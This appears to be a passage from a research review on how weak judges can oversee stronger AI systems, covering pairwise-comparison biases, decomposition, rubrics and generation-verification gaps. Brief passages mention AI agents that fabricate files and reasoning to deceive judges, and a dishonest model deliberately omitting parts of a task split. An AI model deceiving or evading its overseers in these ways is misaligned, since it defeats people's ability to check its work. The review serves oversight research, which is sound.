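When a model compares two answers, its verdict can depend on which one comes first, an error that can't arise when it grades a single answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had models compare pairs of similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

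The judges may have had little else to go on, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a similar problem with newer models. When GPT-4o-mini scored the two answers to each question, the scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. When it had to pick a winner, its choice often changed from one run to the next, so a winner doesn't show that the answers differed meaningfully.

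Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such inconsistency makes judges look worse than they are, because it is concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake matters little. Swapping the tenth-best and eleventh-best answers distorts a ranking far less than swapping the best and the worst. Judges who are unreliable on close pairs can still be reliable on pairs that are far apart in quality. This is reassuring for the bank if the two versions of its software are about equally good, but less so if they only look that way to the engineer.

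Order bias is fairly easy to deal with. Zheng and colleagues suggest asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and calling the result a tie if the verdict changes. Randomizing the order also works when there are many comparisons. Yu proves that with random ordering, order bias makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9% of the time. Stronger judges were evidently harder to fool this way, but the trick was very crude.

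Length may influence experts' judgments too. In *JudgmentBench*, the answers with higher intended quality were also usually longer. Yang and colleagues had some of the lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which answer was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the margin by which the comparisons had beaten chance, assuming that extra length helps better and worse answers equally. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since covering more exceptions in a legal memo takes more words. But the lawyers may have compared answers quickly partly because they could easily see which was longer.

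### When both answers are wrong

The winner of a comparison can still be wrong, and often is when a problem is hard for the model. Zhao and colleagues sampled 200 solutions to one problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Only one solution reached the correct answer, while 124 reached the same wrong one. In 99% of the possible pairs of these solutions, neither is correct. In 38%, both give the same wrong answer, so a judge comparing them would see no disagreement between the answers to suggest an error. Grading worked better here, with the correct solution getting an average grade of 98% and those with the common wrong answer getting 36%.

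Two versions of the payment software could likewise contain the same wrong assumption about how the bank handles refunds. Running both on last year's payments would show no difference, so the engineer would have no reason to look at that part of the code.

Judges can also be bad at telling a near miss from a complete failure. Yu used a model's comparisons to train a program to land the simulated spacecraft on the left half of the pad. Beforehand, the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs. But an untrained program nearly always crashes, so early in training the judge was mostly comparing crashes. In the first trial, the program never learned to land. After Yu added speed and leg contact to the descriptions, the judge was right about 78% of the pairs where one crash was clearly better, but only 53% of the close ones. The program then learned to prefer the left side but landed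 in only 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when the comparisons were always correct.

Seeing two wrong answers can even mislead a judge that can solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. Some of these failures were on elementary questions that it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference answer reduced the failures to 3.

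The overseer could add "both are wrong" as a possible verdict, but it would have to grade the answers to decide whether to use it. It could also compare the new answer with one whose quality is already known. The bank has such an answer in its old payment software, and an engineer who can reliably tell that the new program is better has learned something about its absolute quality. If nobody has done a task acceptably before, the overseer has no comparable answer to use.

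### Learning from two weak answers

Absolute quality matters less in training, where a model can learn from the difference between two weak answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of answers that were both worse than what the models could already write. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Llama 3.1 8B initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered its average to 56.1, but training it to prefer that answer to the worse one raised it to 64.5.

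To check that the difference within a pair was responsible, the researchers ran an experiment with bold section headings, which are easy to count. A smaller Llama model normally used 5.9 headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After training to prefer three headings to two, it used 81, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the number nearly unchanged. In another test, a model improved slightly after training to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model, and got worse when the researchers reversed the pairs.

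The method also worked at a realistic scale. Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time, had been trained on answers that GPT-4o had scored, from models of up to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model but trained it on pairs of answers, one from a 3-billion-parameter model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used no judge and treated the larger model's answer as the better one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks. The preferred answers didn't have to be good, as long as they weren't much worse than the model's own and were sufficiently better than the rejected ones.

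An overseer might therefore compare only answers simple enough to judge, and let a stronger model continue in the same direction. This is more hopeful than the reward-modelling results of Burns and colleagues, but the experiments tested different things. Burns and colleagues used labels from a weak model, whereas the delta-learning experiments used weak answers with labels that were right on average, because larger models usually write better answers. Geng and colleagues leave open whether comparisons between answers of human quality could train a superhuman model. The 81 headings also suggest that if an overseer consistently prefers the wrong thing, the model may go much further in that direction than any answer the overseer has seen.

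## Can a hard judgment be split into easy ones?

An engineer who compares two versions of the payment software still has to judge each as a whole. Decomposition lets the engineer judge one piece at a time. This helps only if people judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, and if the verdicts on the pieces are enough to decide the verdict on the whole. Researchers have tried splitting questions, books, arguments, factual texts and marking schemes. The pieces are often easier to judge, but errors in the separate verdicts add up, and some flaws don't lie in any one piece.

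### Answering a question through smaller ones

Iterated amplification is a training method for tasks that nobody can judge directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as a loop:

1. A person takes a hard question and asks smaller questions whose answers would help.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the hard one.
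3. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without the smaller questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no help and the model learns to answer only the questions a person can answer alone. The model's answers then help the person with slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next. If every question splits into three, an answer after ten rounds depends on about 59,000 of the easiest questions. The person only has to ask useful questions and combine the answers, and never grades an answer to a hard question.

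For example, a person comparing two designs for a public transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits further into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and the model is supposed to learn these from how the person combines the answers. The split can be inefficient as long as it produces a somewhat better answer than the model would give alone.

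Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find its position after 20 shuffles, one can ask for its position after 10, then ask where an item starting from that position ends up after another 10. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

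In these experiments, however, a hand-written program split the tasks, so the results don't show whether people can split real ones, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Their main reason for optimism is that organisations often outperform individuals, even though an organisation's members have conflicting interests that copies of a model wouldn't have.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on a real task, summarising novels, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They used a fixed rule to cut each novel into passages, and a model based on GPT-3 summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until a single summary of the book remained. People provided the training data by writing summaries and choosing the better of two at different levels of this process. They judged each summary only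 against its direct input, either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per item. People can also trace a statement in the final summary back to the passage it came from, as OpenAI notes in *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but summaries written by people scored much higher on average. The model's summaries of whole books also scored well below its summaries at any single stage. Mistakes at lower levels carry over into the levels above, and a judge who sees only the lower-level summaries can't tell that one of them is wrong.

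Splitting the book into parts caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A judge who saw only the same passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also mention clues in mystery novels that become important only later. Even with a better split, the final summary might miss a slow build-up of resentment, because each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

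*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) retrieves passages from the original document and gives them to the model when it merges summaries, to restore some of the lost context. This helps with an ambiguous phrase if the method retrieves the right passage. It seems less likely to help with a theme that no single passage states.

### How errors add up over twenty steps

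The research organisation Ought (2020) had people judge arguments one step at a time. It created short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review. When the judgment was not split, people's verdicts on the claims were no better than chance. Combining their verdicts on the steps was more accurate, because people noticed implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims.

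An argument is sound only if all its steps are, so the obvious rule is to reject an argument if the judge rejects any step. If the judge wrongly rejects each sound step with probability 5%, independently of the others, a sound argument with 20 steps passes with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.36. For 90% of such arguments to pass, the judge could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 190.

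Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on each step raises the probability of accepting all 20 sound steps from 0.36 to about 0.86. The majority accepts each sound step with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993, and 0.993<sup>20</sup> is about 0.86. But if the three judges always make the same mistakes, the probability of accepting all 20 stays at 0.36.

The overseer also wants to stop unsound arguments. Suppose one of the 20 steps is faulty, and a judge catches a faulty step 70% of the time:

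| Verdict on each step | Sound argument passes | Argument with one faulty step passes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 36% | 11% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 86% | 19% |
| Majority of three, half of each judge's errors shared | 58% | 13% |
| Majority of three, all errors shared | 36% | 11% |

Independent voting accepts more faulty arguments than a single judge does, even though it catches the faulty step more often (78% of the time). This is because a single judge rejects many faulty arguments by mistakenly objecting to a sound step. With voting, acceptance is still better evidence that an argument is sound, because a sound argument is 4.6 times as likely to pass as a faulty one, compared with 3.2 times for a single judge.

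Another option is to send only the rejected steps, about one per sound argument, to a second judge. If the second judge is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, 95% of sound arguments pass. But a faulty step is now caught only if both judges reject it, which happens 49% of the time.

Voting doesn't help with mistakes that judges make half the time or more. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment recognised 49% of incorrect assertions, and a majority of three such programmers would do no better. They also accepted only 74% of the correct ones. At that rate, a single programmer would accept all 20 assertions in a program with 20 correct ones about once in 400 tries.

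Verdicts are harder to combine when each one is only a probability and all of them rest on the same assumption, as with the ten studies of whether a model is scheming.

A computer can at least combine the easy judgments without mistakes. In *FormalJudge* (2026), small models only extract simple facts from the record of what an AI agent did, and a logic solver works out what follows. The test used 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and invented reasoning. The solver's lead over the best of these judges grew with the size of the agent. This is encouraging for weak overseers, though the solver can't correct a fact that the small model extracts wrongly, and the benchmark covers only six known types of deception.

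### Checking claims one at a time

Fact-checkers often split a text into claims and look for evidence on each one. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the claims must follow from the text and cover everything verifiable in it. Each claim must also make sense on its own and keep the meaning it had in context. This is harder than cutting a text into sentences. For example, if a report says "It failed because the server was down", the fact-checker has to replace "It" with the thing that failed and keep the "because".

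*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a small model, Llama 3 8B, to break text into claims in five steps. The model splits up the sentences, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, adds other context, and revises any claim that nobody could verify objectively.

Whether splitting a judgment makes checking more accurate depends on the material. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence as mixed, because splitting introduces noise and can make the later checks harder. The gains are clearest for arithmetic. VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted 6 to 92.

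In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) linked claims to evidence using a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. This model found 92.7% of the errors in texts based on a source, slightly more than a full language model given the same source (91.5%), and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it did little better than chance on summaries that paraphrase their source.

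A judge who checks a single claim may need to read only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given the most relevant 11% of the source caught 98% of the errors it caught with the full source. Without any of the source, even the most capable judge did worse than a cheaper judge that had it. So claim-by-claim checking can work well when each error contradicts a particular passage and somebody can find that passage.

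### Flaws that lie between the parts

A text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model break each summary into events and retell them in a different order. In one example, Mike was violent before he and Amy broke up and she went out with John. The reordered version puts her outing with John before the violence, so she seems to have provoked it.

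With GPT-4o mini, FactScore, which checks each fact separately, scored the faithful summary above the misleading one 50.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same model reached 64.2% when it read the summary as a whole. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters stayed close to chance even when they read the whole summary.

The researchers then improved on the claim-by-claim methods by also checking the order of events. A judge can therefore check relations between parts as separate pieces, but only if somebody thinks of them. More generally, *SoK* explains that splitting a text may keep every claim true but lose what a reader would infer from the claims together. The survey found no criterion that guarantees even that the claims stay true.

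Software has the same problem. A rounding rule can be correct in one module but lose money because of how another module uses the result. Some flawed arguments may have no single faulty step, which is also a problem for debate.

### Cheap judges with an answer key

A rubric splits a judgment into criteria instead of dividing the output into parts. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much a judge's ability matters when the judge has a rubric, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and civics. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, extracted the rubrics from the published exam documents. Each rubric contained the official answer, where one existed, and any criteria and point levels in the source.

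Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations then graded every answer three times. They also graded a blank sheet, which always got zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

The choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. Most of the rest came from particular judges scoring particular answers higher or lower. When GPT-5.6 Luna used more reasoning effort to answer, its answers rose from 79.0% to 93.4% of full marks, but when judges used more effort to grade, the marks they gave changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

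Six frontier configurations, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap judges. On average, each configuration differed from the cheap judges' consensus by 3.0 to 3.9 points, while each cheap judge differed from the consensus of the others by 2.3 to 4.2 points.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The measure of reliability is, roughly, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

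reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance)

| What the judge had besides the question | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 |
| Official answer without the criteria | 0.888 |
| Nothing | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, the judges became 7.4 points more generous, and those that reasoned more now graded more accurately.

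The effect varied by question. On one mathematics question and one civics question, which a judge could work out for itself, the judges separated the six writers' answers as clearly as before. On the questions where they needed the official answer, the spread between the writers' scores fell to about a third of its earlier size.

The cheap judges did well because an examining board had already supplied the answers, which someone overseeing a stronger model doesn't have. Without those answers, a judge has to solve the question, and a judge who can do that isn't a weak overseer on that question. The bank could ask a strong model to write the answer key, but then the engineer would have to judge whether the key is right.

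The test was small, and no human examiner graded the answers. The cheap judges were quite capable models, so the results don't show how weak a judge can be and still apply a rubric. The finding that the criteria don't matter comes mostly from questions with fairly definite answers, because only three of the 12 questions were essays without an official answer. On the essays, the judges gave all six writers nearly the same marks whatever guidance the judges had, so either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

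### When the judge disagrees with the key

Even a judge with a reference answer doesn't always follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told thirteen model judges to grade only by whether an answer matched the reference. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements, about what a judge would get by rejecting everything. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%.

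Accuracy dropped less when the wrong answers were plausible. Even with random wrong answers, GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem. Larger models weren't consistently better, though a Qwen model that reasons before answering lost much less accuracy than an ordinary one of the same size.

A judge that rejects a false reference is factually right, even if it breaks the rules of the test. The risk for oversight is that a weak judge would also reject a correct reference that contradicts one of its own mistakes. One of Lee and colleagues' comparisons suggests that this may be less common. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and had it grade with either the correct answer or its own wrong answer as the reference. The judge was about equally accurate with both, even though the correct answer contradicted its own.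 Judges may hold more firmly to what they know well than to their guesses.

A correct reference can also mislead when there are many good answers. When Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct reference summary alongside a news article, the judges lost 82% of the precision they had gained from seeing the article. Reference answers did help on questions with a single answer. The payment software is more like the summary, because two good programs can be organised very differently.

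### Criteria that nobody listed

German examination law doesn't let examiners mark a legal answer as wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it departs from the model solution. They also may not deduct marks for later steps that are wrong only because of an earlier mistake. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, found that nobody had tested an automatic grader on either requirement.

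A model solution alone doesn't make human graders agree. In one study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German law exams, using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18. This suggests that criteria may matter more for open-ended work than they did in Lin's test.

Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric improves a model judge's agreement with human graders more than anything else, although the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* ranked work better by comparing pieces than by using rubrics. Task-specific rubrics usually come from an expert who already knows what a good answer looks like.

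A judge working from a list may not notice a fault that isn't on it. If the bank's rubric has 200 criteria and none mentions refunds in foreign currencies, software that gets them wrong can still receive full marks. The rubric's author didn't think to include them, just as Wentworth's desk buyer never thinks to check the height of the screen. Adding "no other serious problems" as the last criterion would require the hard judgment that the rubric was meant to replace.

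Someone also has to decide how the criteria combine. Software that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 90%, but it is unusable if the criterion it fails is that it never charges a customer twice. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a model turns each rubric into a fixed set of rules before the judge sees any answers. One rule might cap the total score if an answer fails a safety criterion. On four datasets, this method matched the reference scores more often than asking for a score directly or taking a weighted average. It beat Prometheus-style scoring, one of three existing methods in the comparison, by 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, but its scores still matched the reference scores exactly only 33% to 50% of the time.

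### Who makes the split, and who checks it

People can design the split themselves when a task follows a familiar procedure. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) gives the example of software development, with its stages of design, coding, review and testing. The survey also notes that a fixed split can't adapt to the input, so researchers often let a model help. For claims, the small Llama model did all the splitting. Chen and colleagues use a program to check that the model's rules are complete enough to run, but nobody checks by hand whether those rules keep the meaning of the original rubric.

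If the model that wrote the payment software also chooses the pieces, it may leave out the part it overlooked, and a dishonest model could leave parts out deliberately. If the engineer chooses them, the split will depend on what the engineer knows about payments. Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a question is still easier than answering it without help, because the person only has to find the next layer of questions. They expect that a very capable model could eventually do the splitting, and the overseer would then have to judge its choice of questions too.

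Some pieces also remain hard. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next model is scheming. This question is much narrower than whether the next model is safe, but experts may still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate an assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current oversight methods assume one person can judge every piece clearly and correctly.

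An overseer can also split up the job of checking the decomposition. The engineer could go through the software one function at a time and check that some piece covers each one. This would reveal code that nobody had reviewed, but not a requirement missing from both the code and the list.

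## When is an answer easier to check than to find?

After an overseer splits up a hard judgment, someone still has to check the pieces, which saves work only if checking a piece is easier than producing it. Researchers measure this by comparing how well a model produces correct answers with how well it, or another model, recognises them. They call the difference the generation-verification gap, but use the name for two measures that move in opposite directions.

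### A gain and a shortfall

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model improves by filtering its own answers. The model writes many answers, judges each one and keeps those it accepts:

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, and accepts 30 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 45 it keeps, 66.7% are correct, so the gap is 26.7 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest possible improvement, here 26.7/60 = 44%. A judge that accepts answers at random has a gap of zero.

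Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure what a judge fails to pick. The model answers each question several times and the judge chooses one answer:

gap = share of questions with at least one correct answer − share where the judge picks a correct one

If a model gives at least one correct answer to 90 of 100 questions, and the judge picks a correct answer for 70 of them, the gap is 20 points. A perfect judge would pick a correct answer for all 90, so the gap would be zero.

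A better judge makes Song's gap larger and Saad-Falcon's smaller. To keep them apart, we can call Song's the *filtering gain* and Saad-Falcon's the *selection shortfall*.

The gain and the shortfall also depend on things other than the judge. If a model always gives the same answer, there is nothing to filter, so the gain is zero however good the judge is. The shortfall depends on how many answers the model gives. It also depends on lucky guesses, which will make up some of the correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

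### Mathematics, sudoku and code

Song and colleagues tested models from several families on two sets of mathematics problems, with 128 answers to each problem. The smallest models gained nothing under nearly every way of judging the answers, even though some of their answers were correct. Larger models did gain, and when they reasoned before giving a score, the relative gain grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The gains were modest. In one example with the largest Qwen-2 model, each of three ways of judging added 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and keeping only answers that passed all three added 3.7.

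Song and colleagues then had one model judge answers written by another. With the other model held fixed, the gain rose with the judge's capability and fell with the writer's. They attribute the fall to more capable writers making errors that are harder to detect. Both results are discouraging for a weak model overseeing a stronger one. Song and colleagues suggest that having a small model check a larger one might save computing power, but they could not be sure of any gain.

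The gain also shrank to almost nothing after two or three rounds of training a model on the answers it had kept. By then the model's answers had become less varied, possibly because it failed to recognise correct answers that it rarely gave.

A check that is easy in principle can still be too hard for a particular judge. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, since one only has to look for repeated numbers in each row, column and block. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, got 8.8% of its solutions right, and filtering added 17.0 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model got 2.1% right and gained nothing. The smaller models evidently couldn't check the grids reliably. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen people check mathematics during pretraining, but not sudoku.

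Even within code, the gap between the difficulty of finding an answer and that of checking it varies, and two kinds of judges already discussed give a rough idea of the range. If only one program in ten is correct, filtering at the error rates of the six AI reviewers raises the share of correct programs from 10% to 91%. Filtering at the error rates of the programmers who judged assertions raises it only to 14%. This doesn't show that models review code better than people do, because the faults in the two experiments were very different. A program that fails an obvious test is easy to reject, while an assertion that leaves out one case looks much like a complete one.

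### What 33 weak verifiers can do together

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge 100 times each. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method of choosing among those answers picked a correct one. Weaver is their method. The last column gives the highest percentage any judge could have achieved.

| Test | First answer | Most common answer | Weaver's choice | At least one correct |
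|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 78.0 | 83.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.9 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| MMLU College (university subjects) | 82.6 | 84.1 | 94.9 | 96.0 |
| MMLU Pro (harder mixed subjects) | 69.9 | 74.4 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

The selection shortfall was largest in science. The model gave at least one correct answer to 81.0% of those questions, but its most common answer was correct for only 47.4%, a shortfall of 33.6 points. Having a model check the answers itself gave nearly the same results as taking the first answer on all four tests.

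Weaver combines 33 existing models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, some of them reward models and others ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. Averaging their scores gives a bad judge as much influence as a good one, and the success rates of individual judges differed by up to 37.5 points. The average of ten highly ranked reward models picked a correct answer for 69.1% of the questions, hardly better than taking the first answer (68.4%). Weighting the judges by their reliability improved on simple averaging by up to 11.2 points, but learning those weights required many correct labels. With labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy was 20.1% lower on average.

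Weaver therefore estimates each judge's reliability mostly from how often the judges agree. It first turns their scores into yes-or-no verdicts and discards the least useful judges. The rest is easiest to follow with three judges, A, B and C, who make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. If A is right with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

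(share of agreements) − (share of disagreements) = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If a is the probability that A is right, multiplying the two differences that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. So 2a − 1 = 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C. This method needs no labelled answers, but it assumes that the judges do better than chance.

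Once we know the accuracies, we can weight the verdicts. An acceptance from A multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9, one from B by 4 and one from C by 1.5. A rejection divides the odds by the same factor. If the odds start out even and A accepts an answer that B and C both reject, the odds become 9/(4 × 1.5) = 1.5 to 1, so the answer is more likely correct than not even though the majority rejected it.

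Weaver allows a judge's accuracy to differ between correct and wrong answers, so it also needs an estimate of the share of all answers that are correct. It gets this from a labelled 1% of the data, about five to ten examples.

The method's weak point is that it assumes the judges make mistakes independently. If B and C shared some of their mistakes, they might agree on 65% of the answers instead of 56%. The same calculation would then put B's accuracy at 97% and A's at 75%, so Weaver would give B more weight than A, even though A is the better judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

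Even so, Weaver reduced the average shortfall to 4.2 points, from 19.7 when choosing the most common answer. Its average accuracy was 87.7%, slightly higher than the 86.7% that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored with one answer per question. In a smaller version, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and no judge was larger. Accuracy rose from 57.2% when choosing the most common answer to 70.0% with Weaver, slightly below what the 70-billion-parameter model achieved when choosing its most common answer.

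They also trained a single model with 0.4 billion parameters to predict Weaver's verdicts. It retained about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computing power for judging. However, they trained it on 80% of each test's questions and tested it on the remaining 20%, so it may have learned to judge only questions of that kind.

This is encouraging for weak overseers, since many of the 33 judges were much smaller than the model they judged. But none of them judged a model far stronger than the largest judge. Weaver also struggled on very hard competition problems, where few of the 100 answers were correct, and drawing more answers gives an imperfect judge more chances to pick a convincing wrong one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explore refining the method by grouping questions by their proportion of correct answers, but an overseer normally wouldn't know that proportion.

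### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Song and colleagues found almost no gain from filtering on 3,610 factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering changed that figure by less than one point. The researchers had expected this result, because a model that hasn't learned a fact can neither give the answer nor check it.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and tested recall and recognition throughout training. The models saw only plain statements of the facts and never practised answering questions about them. All eight learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could give it themselves. At some points they recognised answers well above chance while recalling almost none. When the researchers continued training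 on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, but recognition declined more slowly and then stabilised.

The same pattern appeared in frontier models with real facts. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time when shown it, and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 about both scores, it will accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time.

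This gap appeared only for moderately familiar facts. The models could do neither task well for facts that are rarely written about, such as old lottery numbers, but could do both for widely reported ones, such as recent stock market closing prices.

The two groups' results are less contradictory than they look. A yes-or-no question is much easier to guess than a basketball score, so knowledge doesn't explain all of the difference between 50% and the other two figures. More importantly, Davidson and colleagues invented the wrong scores for their test, while Song's models had to judge their own mistakes. If GPT 5.4 rejected its own wrong scores as often as the invented ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%, but filtering would gain nothing if the model accepted them as readily as correct scores. A model presumably finds its own mistakes the most plausible, so a judge that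 didn't write the answers may be more useful for checking facts.

Models can also recognize an outdated answer as correct even when they recall the new one. Davidson and colleagues found this after teaching the models a new answer to an old question. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were less likely to reject the wrong song for a position on the weekly music charts if it had held that position a week earlier or later. A judge model that has learned both last year's fee rules and this year's might therefore approve payment software that follows either.

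### Solving a problem without being able to mark it

Some models can do a task but can't judge other people's attempts at it. Frontier models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, but *RealMath-Eval* found that they were poor at marking it. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked 224 exam solutions by real students, with access to the reference solution and a marking scheme for each step. The best model gave the same mark as the expert on 38% of the solutions and differed by two marks or more on 26%. A second person who marked 50 of the solutions agreed exactly with the expert on 82% of them and never differed by two marks.

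Part of the problem was that the models marked by different standards. In 26 of the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was off by two marks or more, the main problem was how it treated the severity of an error, and it often gave partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. These are failures to apply the marking scheme, and they don't necessarily mean that Gemini couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

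Solutions also seem harder to check when their reasoning is unfamiliar. Gemini 3 Pro gave the exact mark on 68% of other models' solutions to the same problems, compared with 38% of the students' solutions. A model overseer may therefore find it easier to judge another model's work than a person's. But if a much stronger model reasons in ways the overseer has never seen, its solutions could be as hard to mark as the students' were.

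GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary mathematics questions that it could solve when asked separately. This may be because a judge that reads a solution follows its reasoning instead of working out the answer independently. An overseer could reduce this problem by solving the question before reading the solution, but only for questions it can solve.

### Judging a question one can't answer

The most direct test of a weak judge would use only questions that it had answered wrongly. Lee and colleagues used such questions but gave the judge a reference answer. The basketball results allow a rough estimate without a reference answer. GPT 5.4 recalled half of the scores. Even if it judged perfectly whenever it could recall the score, it must have accepted at least 60% of the correct scores for the other games and rejected at least 76% of the wrong ones. That averages 68%, compared with 50%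 for guessing. So GPT 5.4 could verify some facts that it couldn't produce, though not reliably.

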